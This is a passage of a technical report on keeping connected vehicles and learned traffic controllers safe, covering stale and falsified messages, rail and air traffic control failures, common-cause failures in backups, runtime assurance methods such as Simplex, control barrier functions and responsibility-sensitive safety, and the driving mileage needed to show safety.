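A time stamp lets the receiver calculate how old a message is. At 25 m/s, a car travels 7.5 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a controller should move a reported position forward before using it. This works only if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. A clock that is wrong by 0.3 seconds causes a 7.5-metre error, even though the message appears current.

The receiver also needs an expiry time after which it discards old data. Suppose the car ahead reports that it is accelerating at 1 m/s², then brakes at 4 m/s² just as the radio fails. If the follower keeps accelerating at the last reported rate for half a second, it will be going 2.5 m/s faster than the car ahead.

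A very short expiry time makes the follower change its following distance needlessly. If a car sends ten messages a second and one in ten gets lost at random, three in a row will go missing about every two minutes, and five in a row about every three hours. Extending the expiry time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds would therefore prevent nearly all false alarms, but the follower would use old data for longer in a real failure. Actual losses tend to come in bursts, for example when a lorry blocks the signal, so long runs of lost messages are more common than this calculation suggests.

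A heartbeat is a short message that a device sends at regular intervals, even when it has no new data to send. Without heartbeats, a signal controller cannot distinguish an empty road from a failed detector, because it receives no messages in either case. A heartbeat confirms only that the device is running and its link works. A camera with a frozen image could keep sending heartbeats, so the receiver should also check whether the readings change as expected.

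Once data expire, the system should switch to a mode that needs less information, which engineers call graceful degradation. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018) describes a controller that normally uses radio data from the two cars ahead. If one car stops sending, the controller relies on the other. If both stop, it falls back on ordinary cruise control with onboard sensors, which is safe only if the gap to the car ahead also widens.

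A car can also widen its gap before the link fails completely. The controller in *An Efficient Safety-oriented Car-following Model for Connected Automated Vehicles Considering Discrete Signals* (2023) adds one second to a timing parameter when more than 10 percent of messages go missing. In simulation with half the messages lost, sudden changes in acceleration still became smaller along the line of cars, but the cars needed more space. *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) simulated lines of 5 to 25 vehicles with losses of up to 60 percent. Keeping a constant time gap worked better than keeping a constant distance. A longer time gap improved stability but reduced the number of cars the road could carry.

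Expiry times also matter for mathematical proofs of safety. *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications* (Rodrigues da Silva and Lin, 2016) proves that a class of radio-linked controllers prevents any collision that would be the following car's fault. The proof assumes a known maximum message delay, which no radio link can guarantee during a long outage. An expiry time limits the age of the data the controller uses, but the fallback mode that takes over when the data expires needs its own proof.

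### False messages and positioning interference

Some signal controllers plan their timings using radio messages from approaching vehicles. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (2020) distinguishes taking over the signal equipment from sending it false vehicle data. False data can be harder to notice because the controller works normally and calculates sensible timings for traffic that does not exist. *A Blockchain-Based Architecture for Traffic Signal Control Systems* (2019) describes earlier research in which false data about one vehicle caused congestion. The controller had only five to seven seconds for each decision and too little computing power to check the data in that time.

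Interference with satellite positioning can make uncompromised vehicles send false reports. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals so that a receiver can no longer calculate its position, while spoofing imitates the signals so that it calculates a wrong one. Either can affect every receiver in an area at once, which makes it a common-cause failure. Many devices also set their clocks by satellite, so interference may corrupt their time stamps.

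A robotaxi can check its satellite position against its wheel speeds and lidar readings, but a dispatch system or signal controller that receives only coordinates has nothing to check them against. The car should therefore report how certain its position is, and the receiving system should rely less on uncertain reports.

Authentication checks who sent a message. The sender adds a digital signature that only a holder of its secret key can produce, and the receiver verifies it. This stops an outsider from inventing a vehicle or altering a genuine message on the way. If the signature also covers the time stamp, the receiver can reject a recording of an old message. But checking signatures takes time. If 200 cars each send ten messages a second and each check takes one millisecond, a single processor needs two seconds to check one second's messages, so even genuine messages would be delayed.

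Authentication does not show that a message is true. A genuine car with a faulty sensor, a spoofed position or hacked software can send a false report with a valid signature. Authentication also does not prevent jamming or lost messages. An operator can cancel the key of a device that reports falsely, but only after someone has identified the device.

Receivers therefore need independent evidence to check messages against. A signal controller can compare a reported queue with data from the coils in the road, and limit how much extra green time it gives to vehicles that appear only in radio messages. Massow and colleagues have each car in a platoon use messages from only the car directly ahead, partly because the follower can verify them with its own radar or camera. A message from a car five places ahead would give earlier warning of braking, but the follower's sensors usually cannot detect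 that car, so the follower would have to choose how hard to brake based on a report it cannot check.

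## What have failures in rail and air traffic control shown?

Railways and air traffic services have relied on networked control for decades, and official investigators publish long reports when it fails. The systems in the three cases below used circuits and rules written by engineers, not machine learning. The cases still matter for robotaxis and learned signal controllers because the faults lay mainly in untested assumptions and in safeguards that shared a weakness with the system they protected, and learned software can have both problems.

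### The undetected train at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train in Washington, D.C., ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the control system had stopped detecting the stationary train and was still sending the moving train a 55 mph speed command at the moment of impact.

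Metrorail detected trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends an audio-frequency signal into the rails at one end of a section, and a receiver picks it up at the other. If the section is empty, the signal arrives and keeps a relay raised, which indicates that the section is vacant. A train's wheels and axles short-circuit the rails, so the signal disappears, the relay drops, and the system treats the section as occupied. This design protects against many ordinary faults, such as a dead transmitter, because they also make the relay drop.

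The design depended on the right kind of signal reaching the receiver only through the rails. But the transmitter's amplifier also produced an unwanted oscillation, which leaked through the metal equipment racks to the receiver and imitated the real signal. On 17 June, a crew finished replacing part of the circuit and had to raise the transmitter power from 30 to 55 percent to make the relay work. At that power, the leaked signal was strong enough to hold the relay up even with a train on the section.

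For five days, the circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. A train that receives no speed command defaults to 0 mph, so each one began to slow when the system stopped detecting it. Most had enough speed to coast into the next section, where the system detected them again. On 22 June, one train was following another closely in heavy traffic and entered the section at only about 25 mph. The 0 mph default, a fail-safe measure, brought it to a complete stop within the 738-foot section, where the system could not detect it, and the system then sent the next train forward. That train's operator could not see round the curve and applied the emergency brake too late to stop.

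Metrorail had received a warning in 2005, when two operators near Rosslyn station had to brake because the system had stopped detecting the trains ahead. They stopped about 50 and 20 feet short of those trains. Engineers then introduced a test in which technicians imitate a train by connecting the rails electrically in the middle of a section as well as at the transmitter end. None of the technicians NTSB interviewed knew about this test. During a routine inspection on 17 June, technicians tested the faulty circuit only near the transmitter, by their own account, and it passed.

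The control centre's software also raised alarms about the circuit, but it produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week across the network and cleared each one after 60 seconds if nobody responded. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger.

After the crash, technicians tested 1,482 circuits and found a similar leak in 82, eight of which needed correction. The NTSB recommended removing all modules of that generation and regularly inspecting the system for the fault. It also called for software that checks in real time for trains that disappear from detection. Such a check is valuable because it can work whatever caused the detection failure. A train cannot leave one section without entering the next, but the collision-protection software used only current readings and kept no record of where trains had been.

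### The missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits, which appear on a screen in the cab. Late on 19 October 2017, this computer restarted itself after a train requested a stretch of track that the system had already given to another train. Such restarts, which the designers intended as a safe response to conflicts, happened 10 to 12 times a year.

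A restart erased the temporary speed limits from the computer's memory. A separate server should have sent them again but did not, probably because of a corrupted database, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

Signallers were supposed to catch such an error by comparing the limits on a terminal with a printed list before they let trains move. This check relied on the terminal showing the limits that the radio block centre currently held. However, the part of the server program that had failed to transfer the limits also supplied the terminal's updates. The terminal therefore kept showing the limits from before the restart, with green flags to indicate that they were in force, and it enabled the button for resuming service.

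The next morning, four trains ran without the seven temporary speed limits, which were all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. One train went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, but nobody was hurt. The first three drivers reported nothing, although the rules required them to know the limits from their weekly notices. Staff learned of the fault only when the fourth driver reported a problem with his screen. The server would have displayed an error message during the restart, but it was in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

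Signallers and drivers fell back on spoken and written instructions until normal service resumed at 15:50. Before then, a test train ran slowly through the area while its driver confirmed that the limits appeared in the cab. RAIB could not confirm that the database was corrupt because staff had not saved the event logs before the system overwrote them.

The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had based much of its safety documentation on a French high-speed line that was still in development. Engineers on that project later moved temporary limits into memory that survives a restart, because signallers there had no terminal to check them on. This also happened to remove the weakness. Ansaldo STS considered the change unnecessary in Wales because the signallers there already checked the screen.

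The investigators recommended a technical solution that would make the signallers' check unnecessary. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023) still listed the recommendation as open in June 2023. Stewart (2024), in the rail regulator's letter *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, reported it as closed, more than six years after the incident. The regulator can close a recommendation when an organisation has acted on it or justified not acting, so closure alone does not prove that engineers installed a fix.

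### The flight plan that stopped two computers

On 28 August 2023, an airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included a waypoint at Devil's Lake in North Dakota, whose code is DVL. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added further waypoints as usual, including Deauville in northern France, which has the same code.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned from an outside panel, describes how software at NATS, the UK's air traffic control company, processed the plan. The software searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because the airline had not listed them in the original plan. It then accepted Deauville because its code, DVL, appeared in that plan, where it actually meant Devil's Lake. With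 Deauville as the exit point, the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it.

The main system disconnected itself to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same error and disconnected itself too. Both had shut down within about 20 seconds of the plan arriving.

NATS's specification required the software to handle duplicate codes, but the programmers missed the requirement and testing did not reveal the omission. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, said they could not reasonably have foreseen this flight, since the system had processed over 15 million plans without such a case arising. That defence is weaker for the backup, which was mainly meant to cover hardware failures, because its design left it exposed to any plan that stopped the main system.

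Recovery was slow because the faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again and shut down. The on-call engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site, and staff contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, only after more than four hours. The company estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

In the meantime, staff entered flight plans by hand, which cut capacity from about 800 plans an hour to about 60. NATS limited UK airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and to 30 an hour from 13:00, and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The disruption affected over 700,000 people. According to the trade publication Aviation News, about 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours and 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million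 to £100 million. NATS received no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure.

NATS quickly added filters to block the same combination of waypoints. The panel wanted broader changes, including a review of how NATS tests software and where it uses identical programs in main and backup systems.

### How shared faults undermine a backup

Engineers can overestimate the value of a backup if they assume that it fails independently. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 demands, or once in a million. But some failures may have a cause that disables both. If p is the probability that one channel fails and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause, the probability of losing both is

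P = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. Both channels then fail together about once in 20,000 demands, roughly 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | 91,000 demands |
| 5% | 20,000 demands |
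| 10% | 9,900 demands |
| 100% | 1,000 demands |

A third identical channel barely helps if the common cause disables all three, because the probability of that shared failure stays the same. Making each channel ten times as reliable cuts double failures by a factor of about ten, compared with a hundred if the channels failed independently.

β depends on the type of fault. NATS's two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, so β was probably low for a fire or a broken component, but it was 100 percent for the flight plan from Los Angeles. Similarly, if a robotaxi has two computers running the same trained network on the same camera image, the second protects against a broken chip but will normally repeat the first one's mistake about the image.

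### Diverse backups

A diverse backup does the same job in a different way, so that one fault is less likely to stop both systems. NATS uses different software for the main and backup systems in its most safety-critical equipment, such as radar and radio. It told the CAA's panel that cost was the main obstacle to doing this elsewhere, since engineers have to develop, integrate and check two programs. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic service that used different backup software for flight plans.

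A second, separately written program might well have handled the flight to Paris without failing, because the specification was right and the error was in the code. Having two programs helps less when the specification is wrong, since both teams can build the same mistake into their programs.

A diverse check can be much simpler than a second complete system. On the Cambrian line, a small separate program could have read the speed limits directly from the radio block centre and compared them with the signallers' list. The test train did much the same by checking what reached the cab.

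NATS could also have kept the failed plan away from the backup. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this. NATS objected that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected, and Frequentis Comsoft warned that later messages might depend on the missing one. Despite these difficulties, the software could have set aside the first plan and its updates, alerted staff, and shut down only if several more plans failed. The panel also concluded that the system should have isolated the plan or otherwise limited its effects.

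People working by hand provide a backup that works very differently from the automatic system, but they are usually slow. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, to replace 80 percent of the automatic system's capacity. Even if the extra staff prevented all the losses, such a failure would have to happen at least once every seven to nine years for them to pay for themselves. In practice they would prevent only part of the losses, and NATS warned that so much manual entry would introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted that hiring them was not worthwhile, but asked NATS to look for cheaper ways to maintain capacity.

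### When to stop and when to keep going

The 0 mph default at Fort Totten, the restart in Wales and the shutdown at NATS were all fail-safe responses that worked as designed. In each case, the harm or danger came from how the rest of the network responded.

A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, which is harder than stopping safely. If two channels disagree, the system can detect an error but may not be able to tell which channel is wrong, so it may have to stop. With three channels, it can use the output of the two that agree. This works only if the channels fail in different ways, because three copies of the same program can all give the same wrong answer.

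Many systems combine the two approaches. When NATS's flight-plan computers stopped, its controllers continued to manage aircraft in a reduced mode. The controllers' system held plans for the next four hours, but these became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route. NATS estimated that staff could keep up with the changes by hand for only about two hours before they had to restrict traffic.

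A train can usually stop safely because its brakes hold it in place, trains on the next track cannot swerve into it, and the signalling keeps following trains at a distance. But the signalling has to detect the stopped train, which it failed to do at Fort Totten. A long stop also has drawbacks, especially if passengers are stuck in a tunnel or try to walk along the track.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it burns fuel while it waits, and controllers must keep it apart from other aircraft. Air traffic managers can hold flights on the ground, but on 28 August their restrictions did not cover aircraft already in the air or departures from airports outside Europe and neighbouring regions. NATS therefore used most of its manual capacity to update the plans of aircraft already flying.

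A car can stop almost anywhere, but no signalling system keeps the road behind it clear. Many stopped cars can also obstruct a whole district, as in the San Francisco blackout. A single robotaxi with failing brakes should still stop as soon as it safely can, but a fleet that loses contact with its remote assistants needs to continue in a reduced mode rather than stopping.

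## How can a learned controller be kept within safe limits while it runs?

In runtime assurance, a small, separate mechanism checks each command from the learned controller and replaces any that would take the vehicle outside a defined safe region. Engineers then have to verify only that mechanism and its fallback. They cannot yet prove that a large neural network will never command a dangerous action, because current methods of mathematical verification don't scale to networks of the size that drive cars.

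The method also works when a person is in control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

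### The Simplex design

Simplex is a form of runtime assurance that dates from the 1990s. It has an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler backup that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the monitor's rule, which in simplified notation is

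u = u_des if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and u = u_b otherwise

Here u is the command that reaches the vehicle, u_des is the advanced controller's command and u_b is the backup's. The safe set contains the states from which the vehicle can stay within its safety limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. The car has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot brake in time.

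The monitor therefore has to switch before the last moment at which the backup could still prevent a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry, and the backup brakes at 4 m/s². The car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and lets the car continue when it is 51 metres from the lorry, the car will be 49 metres away at the next check, which is too close to stop in time.

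The margin must also allow for what the advanced controller may do between checks. If it accelerates the car at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2 metres and then needs 51.5 metres to stop, so the monitor must reject that command at any distance below about 53.5 metres. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the limit rises by 4 metres.

If the safety boundary is very cautious, the backup takes over when the advanced controller could safely have continued. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reduces this problem by using several verified backups, each with its own region from which it can recover safely. The software works out the safe region for the current context and switches between backups, which gives the advanced controller more freedom. In tests with mobile robots following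 paths, the system stayed safe both when the researchers injected faults and when the advanced controller had learned by imitating examples.

Engineers can update the advanced controller without verifying the monitor again, because the monitor does not depend on how that controller works. This would suit robotaxi companies, which change their software often. In August 2025, Waymo introduced an error that let its cars drive past school buses with their stop arms out. A monitor with a rule against this could have prevented it, provided the car recognised the stop arm. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller.

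### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor either passes a command unchanged or hands over to the backup. A filter based on a control barrier function can instead make a small correction. The function h gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, allow more general functions of h on the right-hand side, but *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that engineers often use a constant factor.

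The rule limits how quickly the vehicle may approach the edge. Even if h falls at the fastest permitted rate, it follows h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. If sensor noise or a modelling error takes the vehicle slightly outside the region, h becomes negative, so −αh becomes positive and the rule requires h to rise, which brings the vehicle back.

The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the learned controller's command. In the notation of the Simplex rule, it finds the u that minimises ½‖u − u_des‖² while satisfying the barrier condition.

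For the car approaching the lorry, h can be the distance left over after braking to a stop:

h = d − v²/(2b)

where d is the distance to the lorry, v is the car's speed and b is the braking rate of 4 m/s². If the car accelerates at a, then dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b). The barrier condition therefore limits the acceleration to

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The table shows this limit at 20 m/s with α = 0.5 per second.

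| Distance to the lorry | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 50 m | 1 m/s² |
| 90 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 70 m | 20 m | −2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 | −4 m/s² |

If the learned controller commands a constant speed at a distance of 70 metres, the filter makes the car brake at 2 m/s². If the controller is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. A larger α would let the car get closer before the filter intervened.

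Choosing h is harder than applying the rule. If h were simply the distance to the lorry, dh/dt would equal −v however hard the car braked at that instant, so this form of the rule could not determine how hard to brake. Engineers have extended the method to such cases.

A filter also needs at least one permitted action to choose from. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that safety rules can conflict with the limits of brakes or motors, leaving the filter with no solution. In the example, this happens on a wet road if the filter requires 4 m/s² and the tyres can deliver only 3. For vehicles whose motion follows linear equations, the paper gives engineers tests to identify such conflicts in advance.

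Jäger and colleagues mention that filters can also cause chattering, or rapid switching between commands. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes another side effect, in which filters create new resting points where a robot may settle without reaching its goal. Still, the method has moved beyond simulation, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes its use on a modified F-16.

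### Responsibility-sensitive safety

A filter can handle a stationary lorry more easily than moving traffic, where it also has to make assumptions about how other drivers will behave. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), by researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, explains that a car in the middle lane of a busy freeway cannot rule out that a neighbour will swerve into it. The paper therefore proposes a narrower goal, called responsibility-sensitive safety, under which an automated car must never cause a collision and must allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Its rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding crashes that others would cause.

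For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)}

The distance d_min runs from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a_max. It then brakes at b_min or more, while the front car brakes at b_max or less.

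The table shows this calculation for two cars at 20 m/s, with a_max = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the original speed during the response | 10.0 m | 20.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.4 m | 1.5 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 57.8 m | 66.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
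| Minimum safe distance | 43 m | 63 m |

Much of the distance comes from assuming that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car will. If both braked at 8 m/s², the minimum distance for a half-second response time would be only about 14 metres.

When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking within its response time. It must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car may not start until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules will not hit the car in front, as long as the front car never brakes harder than b_max or drives backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, software that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the result for following distance, and produced program code to which the proof still applies.

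Such a proof cannot show that the assumed braking rates are right. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 5 metres less. A car following at the 43-metre minimum and responding as weakly as the rules allow would then hit it at about 23 km/h.

Planning for the front car to brake harder removes this risk, but the longer gaps mean a lane carries fewer cars. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the minimum distance would be 68 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could then carry about 980 cars an hour at 20 m/s, compared with about 1,500 at the 43-metre minimum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the assumed braking values. This is sensible because a company choosing them alone could make its cars faster by making optimistic assumptions about everyone else.

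### Shielding a signal controller

Software trained by reinforcement learning may try dangerous actions while it learns. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers often use the term "shield" for a runtime assurance mechanism that blocks such actions during training. The same mechanism can stay in place once the controller is in use.

A learned signal controller must never show conflicting greens. A junction with eight traffic movements has 2⁸ = 256 combinations of green and red. Engineers can check every one against a list of movements whose paths cross, which they could not do for all the situations a car might meet. Before each decision, the shield removes any choice that conflicts with lights that are still green or amber. If the east–west road has green and the controller requests green for north–south, the shield first turns the east–west lights amber, then holds every light red for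 a short period.

A penalty in the reward function would make conflicting greens rare but not impossible. If a trained controller made a decision every five seconds at each of 100 junctions, it would make about 1.7 million decisions a day. Even if it chose conflicting greens only once in a million decisions, they would occur almost twice a day across the network. A working shield blocks them all, and engineers can still penalise blocked requests during training so that the controller doesn't come to rely on the shield.

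A controller could obey this rule by keeping every light red forever. Ames and colleagues distinguish safety, which means that bad things do not happen, from liveness, which means that good things eventually do. The shield therefore also needs a liveness rule, such as a maximum waiting time for each approach. It needs reliable information about the lamps too, because a command for red does not protect anyone if the signal still shows green.

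### Using learned information in the safety layer

A car that brakes for every obstacle can be safe but useless. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for automated cars, adds a safety layer with a simple lidar detector to a learned driving system. Geometry guarantees that the detector will find any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. However, the safety layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

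*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use lane markings detected by the learned system. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles farther away. If the learned system's plan is unsafe, the safety layer reports which limits the plan violates and requests a new one. If the new plan is also unsafe, the safety layer brakes.

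Safety standards generally bar unverified information from a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues prove that a safety layer can use such information if it comes from a function independent of the obstacle detection that the layer checks. They rule out information from any processing step that feeds obstacle detection, because an error there could cause errors in both obstacle detection and the safety layer.

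The researchers ran 60 tests in the driving simulator CARLA, ten for each combination of three systems and two obstacle positions. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed commands recorded on an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system crashed every time it ran without a safety design. Both safety designs prevented every crash by stopping the car, so neither finished the route.

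No system crashed when the obstacle was near the lane. The learned system on its own finished all ten runs, the new design finished seven and Perception Simplex finished one. Successful runs took about 15 seconds with the new design, compared with 10.5 seconds for the learned system on its own.

In a separate test of replanning, the car finished 29 of 39 runs. This test used another simulator because the learned system in CARLA could not accept the safety layer's limits. Nobody has yet tested both directions of communication together.

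The tests in CARLA took place in clear weather with no other traffic, and the guarantee assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. The evaluation also assumed that lane detection was correct. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error causes a failure directly, f₂ the probability that an unchecked obstacle error does, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors occur, the probability of failure is f₁ in the older design and

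f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)

in the new one. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, but that depends on the numbers. With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability rises from 10 to about 50 percent. Both errors could easily occur together, since the same network produces the lane and obstacle estimates from the same camera and lidar data. Fog or an unfamiliar road layout could therefore be a common cause.

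### Safe commands that lead to the wrong place

A car can avoid every collision and still drive into a closed freeway lane. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extend the monitor to check the requirements of the trip as well. Before the car carries out a command, the software predicts its position and progress several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would become unsafe, enter a restricted area, miss a required checkpoint or use up its allotted time or fuel. The car then slows down and keeps to a lane instead.

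The study tested six methods in a highway simulator, with 108 runs each, and inserted errors into the route commands. The new monitor raised the share of successful trips from 44 to 73 percent and cut the share with restricted-area violations from 31 to 15 percent. A Simplex monitor that checked only physical safety detected none of the route errors, and its success rate stayed at 44 percent. In a smaller test with a learned controller, the new monitor raised the success rate from 28 to 75 percent.

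When the monitor looked only one or two steps ahead, the success rates were 52 and 54 percent, because it often detected a problem too late. Looking four steps ahead raised the rate to 72 percent, and looking further added almost nothing. In runs without inserted errors, the monitor wrongly rejected 8 percent of feasible commands when it looked four steps ahead.

Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed trips. The fallback had started in all of them but was not enough, and in 24 the car broke a physical safety limit. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of the failures. A better monitor would not have helped in most of these cases, because slowing down and keeping to a lane could no longer prevent the failure.

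The simulator also gave the monitor the locations of the restricted areas. A robotaxi at a line of cones often has to identify the closed lane itself, and a monitor cannot enforce a closure that the car has not recognised.

### What the guarantee depends on

A safety guarantee of this kind holds only if the assumptions in its proof are true. Accurate perception is often the weakest of these assumptions. Suppose the lorry in the earlier example is 40 metres away but the sensors report 80. The filter calculates that h is 30 metres and requires only gentle braking at 1 m/s². The true value of h is −10 metres, so the car can no longer stop in time.

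Engineers can add a margin for known measurement errors. If the reported distance may be 5 metres too long and the reported speed 1 m/s too low, calculating h for the worst case reduces it by about 10 metres. A detector could widen the margin further when the input is unfamiliar. A wider margin does not help if the car fails to detect the lorry at all. A separate sensor with its own simple software gives better protection, as long as the same conditions do not blind it too.

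A filter also enforces only the limits that engineers wrote down. The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the flood and drove on, and a following-distance rule would not have stopped it. That rule would not cover a police officer's signal or a fire hose across the road either. Engineers could add rules for all three, but each would need reliable perception and a safe response.

Assumptions about other road users limit the guarantee further. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) supports excluding crashes for which another driver is solely responsible, and says that such methods can guarantee that a car will not cause a collision in the next one or two seconds. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it is a poor guide to how often passengers will get hurt. For example, a filter may have followed every rule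 even if it brakes needlessly and a tailgating driver hits the car.

The fallback must also be safe where the car uses it. Braking in the lane may be safe on an empty street but not on a railway crossing. Pulling over can also be dangerous. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian while moving to the side of the road. Engineers therefore have to verify the fallback for every place and situation in which the monitor may trigger it, or keep the car out of places where no fallback works. For example, the car should not enter a railway crossing until there is room for it on the far side.

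### When every car is safe and none can move

Filters that are each safe can still cause gridlock. Suppose four automated cars enter a junction from different directions, and each stops with its front bumper just short of the side of the next car. Moving forward would cause a collision, so each filter keeps its car where it is, and none can leave. Proving that each filter is safe does not rule this out, because the proof does not require any car to make progress.

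A similar conflict can arise between network controllers. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) gives an example from telecommunications, where separate programs manage energy, capacity and service quality. One program plans to switch off a radio channel because demand is low, and a check approves the plan. Before the program acts, another predicts a rise in demand and needs the channel's capacity. Both decisions were reasonable when the programs made them, but the approval is now out of date.

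Belter and Głąbowski propose recording each decision together with its assumptions and the resources it depends on. An assurance layer would check these again before the action takes place, and could then accept, change, delay or reject the action. In the example, it reduces the channel's power instead of switching the channel off. The proposal is still a concept, with no experimental results. The checks would have to be fast, since some mobile-network controllers act within 10 milliseconds to a second.

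The same problem could occur on the roads. A signal controller might extend a green light because the next street has room for 20 cars, while a robotaxi company is sending 15 cars into it from another direction. If the signal controller checked the space again before each extension, it could hold some of the traffic back. A shared assurance layer could prevent the conflict earlier, but it would need live data from both the city and the company, and a rule for which has priority. Belter and Głąbowski do not settle the question of priority even for telecommunications.

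It is easier to keep the four cars from getting stuck in the junction than to free them afterwards. A car could reserve space on the far side before entering, or the cars could follow a fixed order of priority. Once they are stuck, one of them has to reverse, and its filter will allow that only if the road behind it is clear.

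## How much driving data does it take to show that a system is safe?

Because the proof behind a safety filter rests on assumptions, developers and regulators also track outcomes on the road, such as injuries and deaths. How far the vehicles must drive to provide enough data depends mainly on how rare the outcome is. Data from a large fleet can show within weeks that the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, but showing the same for deaths may take years.

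### The rule of three

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently, at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability that a fleet drives n miles without one is

e^(−λn)

After n miles without a fatal crash, engineers can reject any rate so high that such a record would have had less than a 5 percent chance. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, so

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

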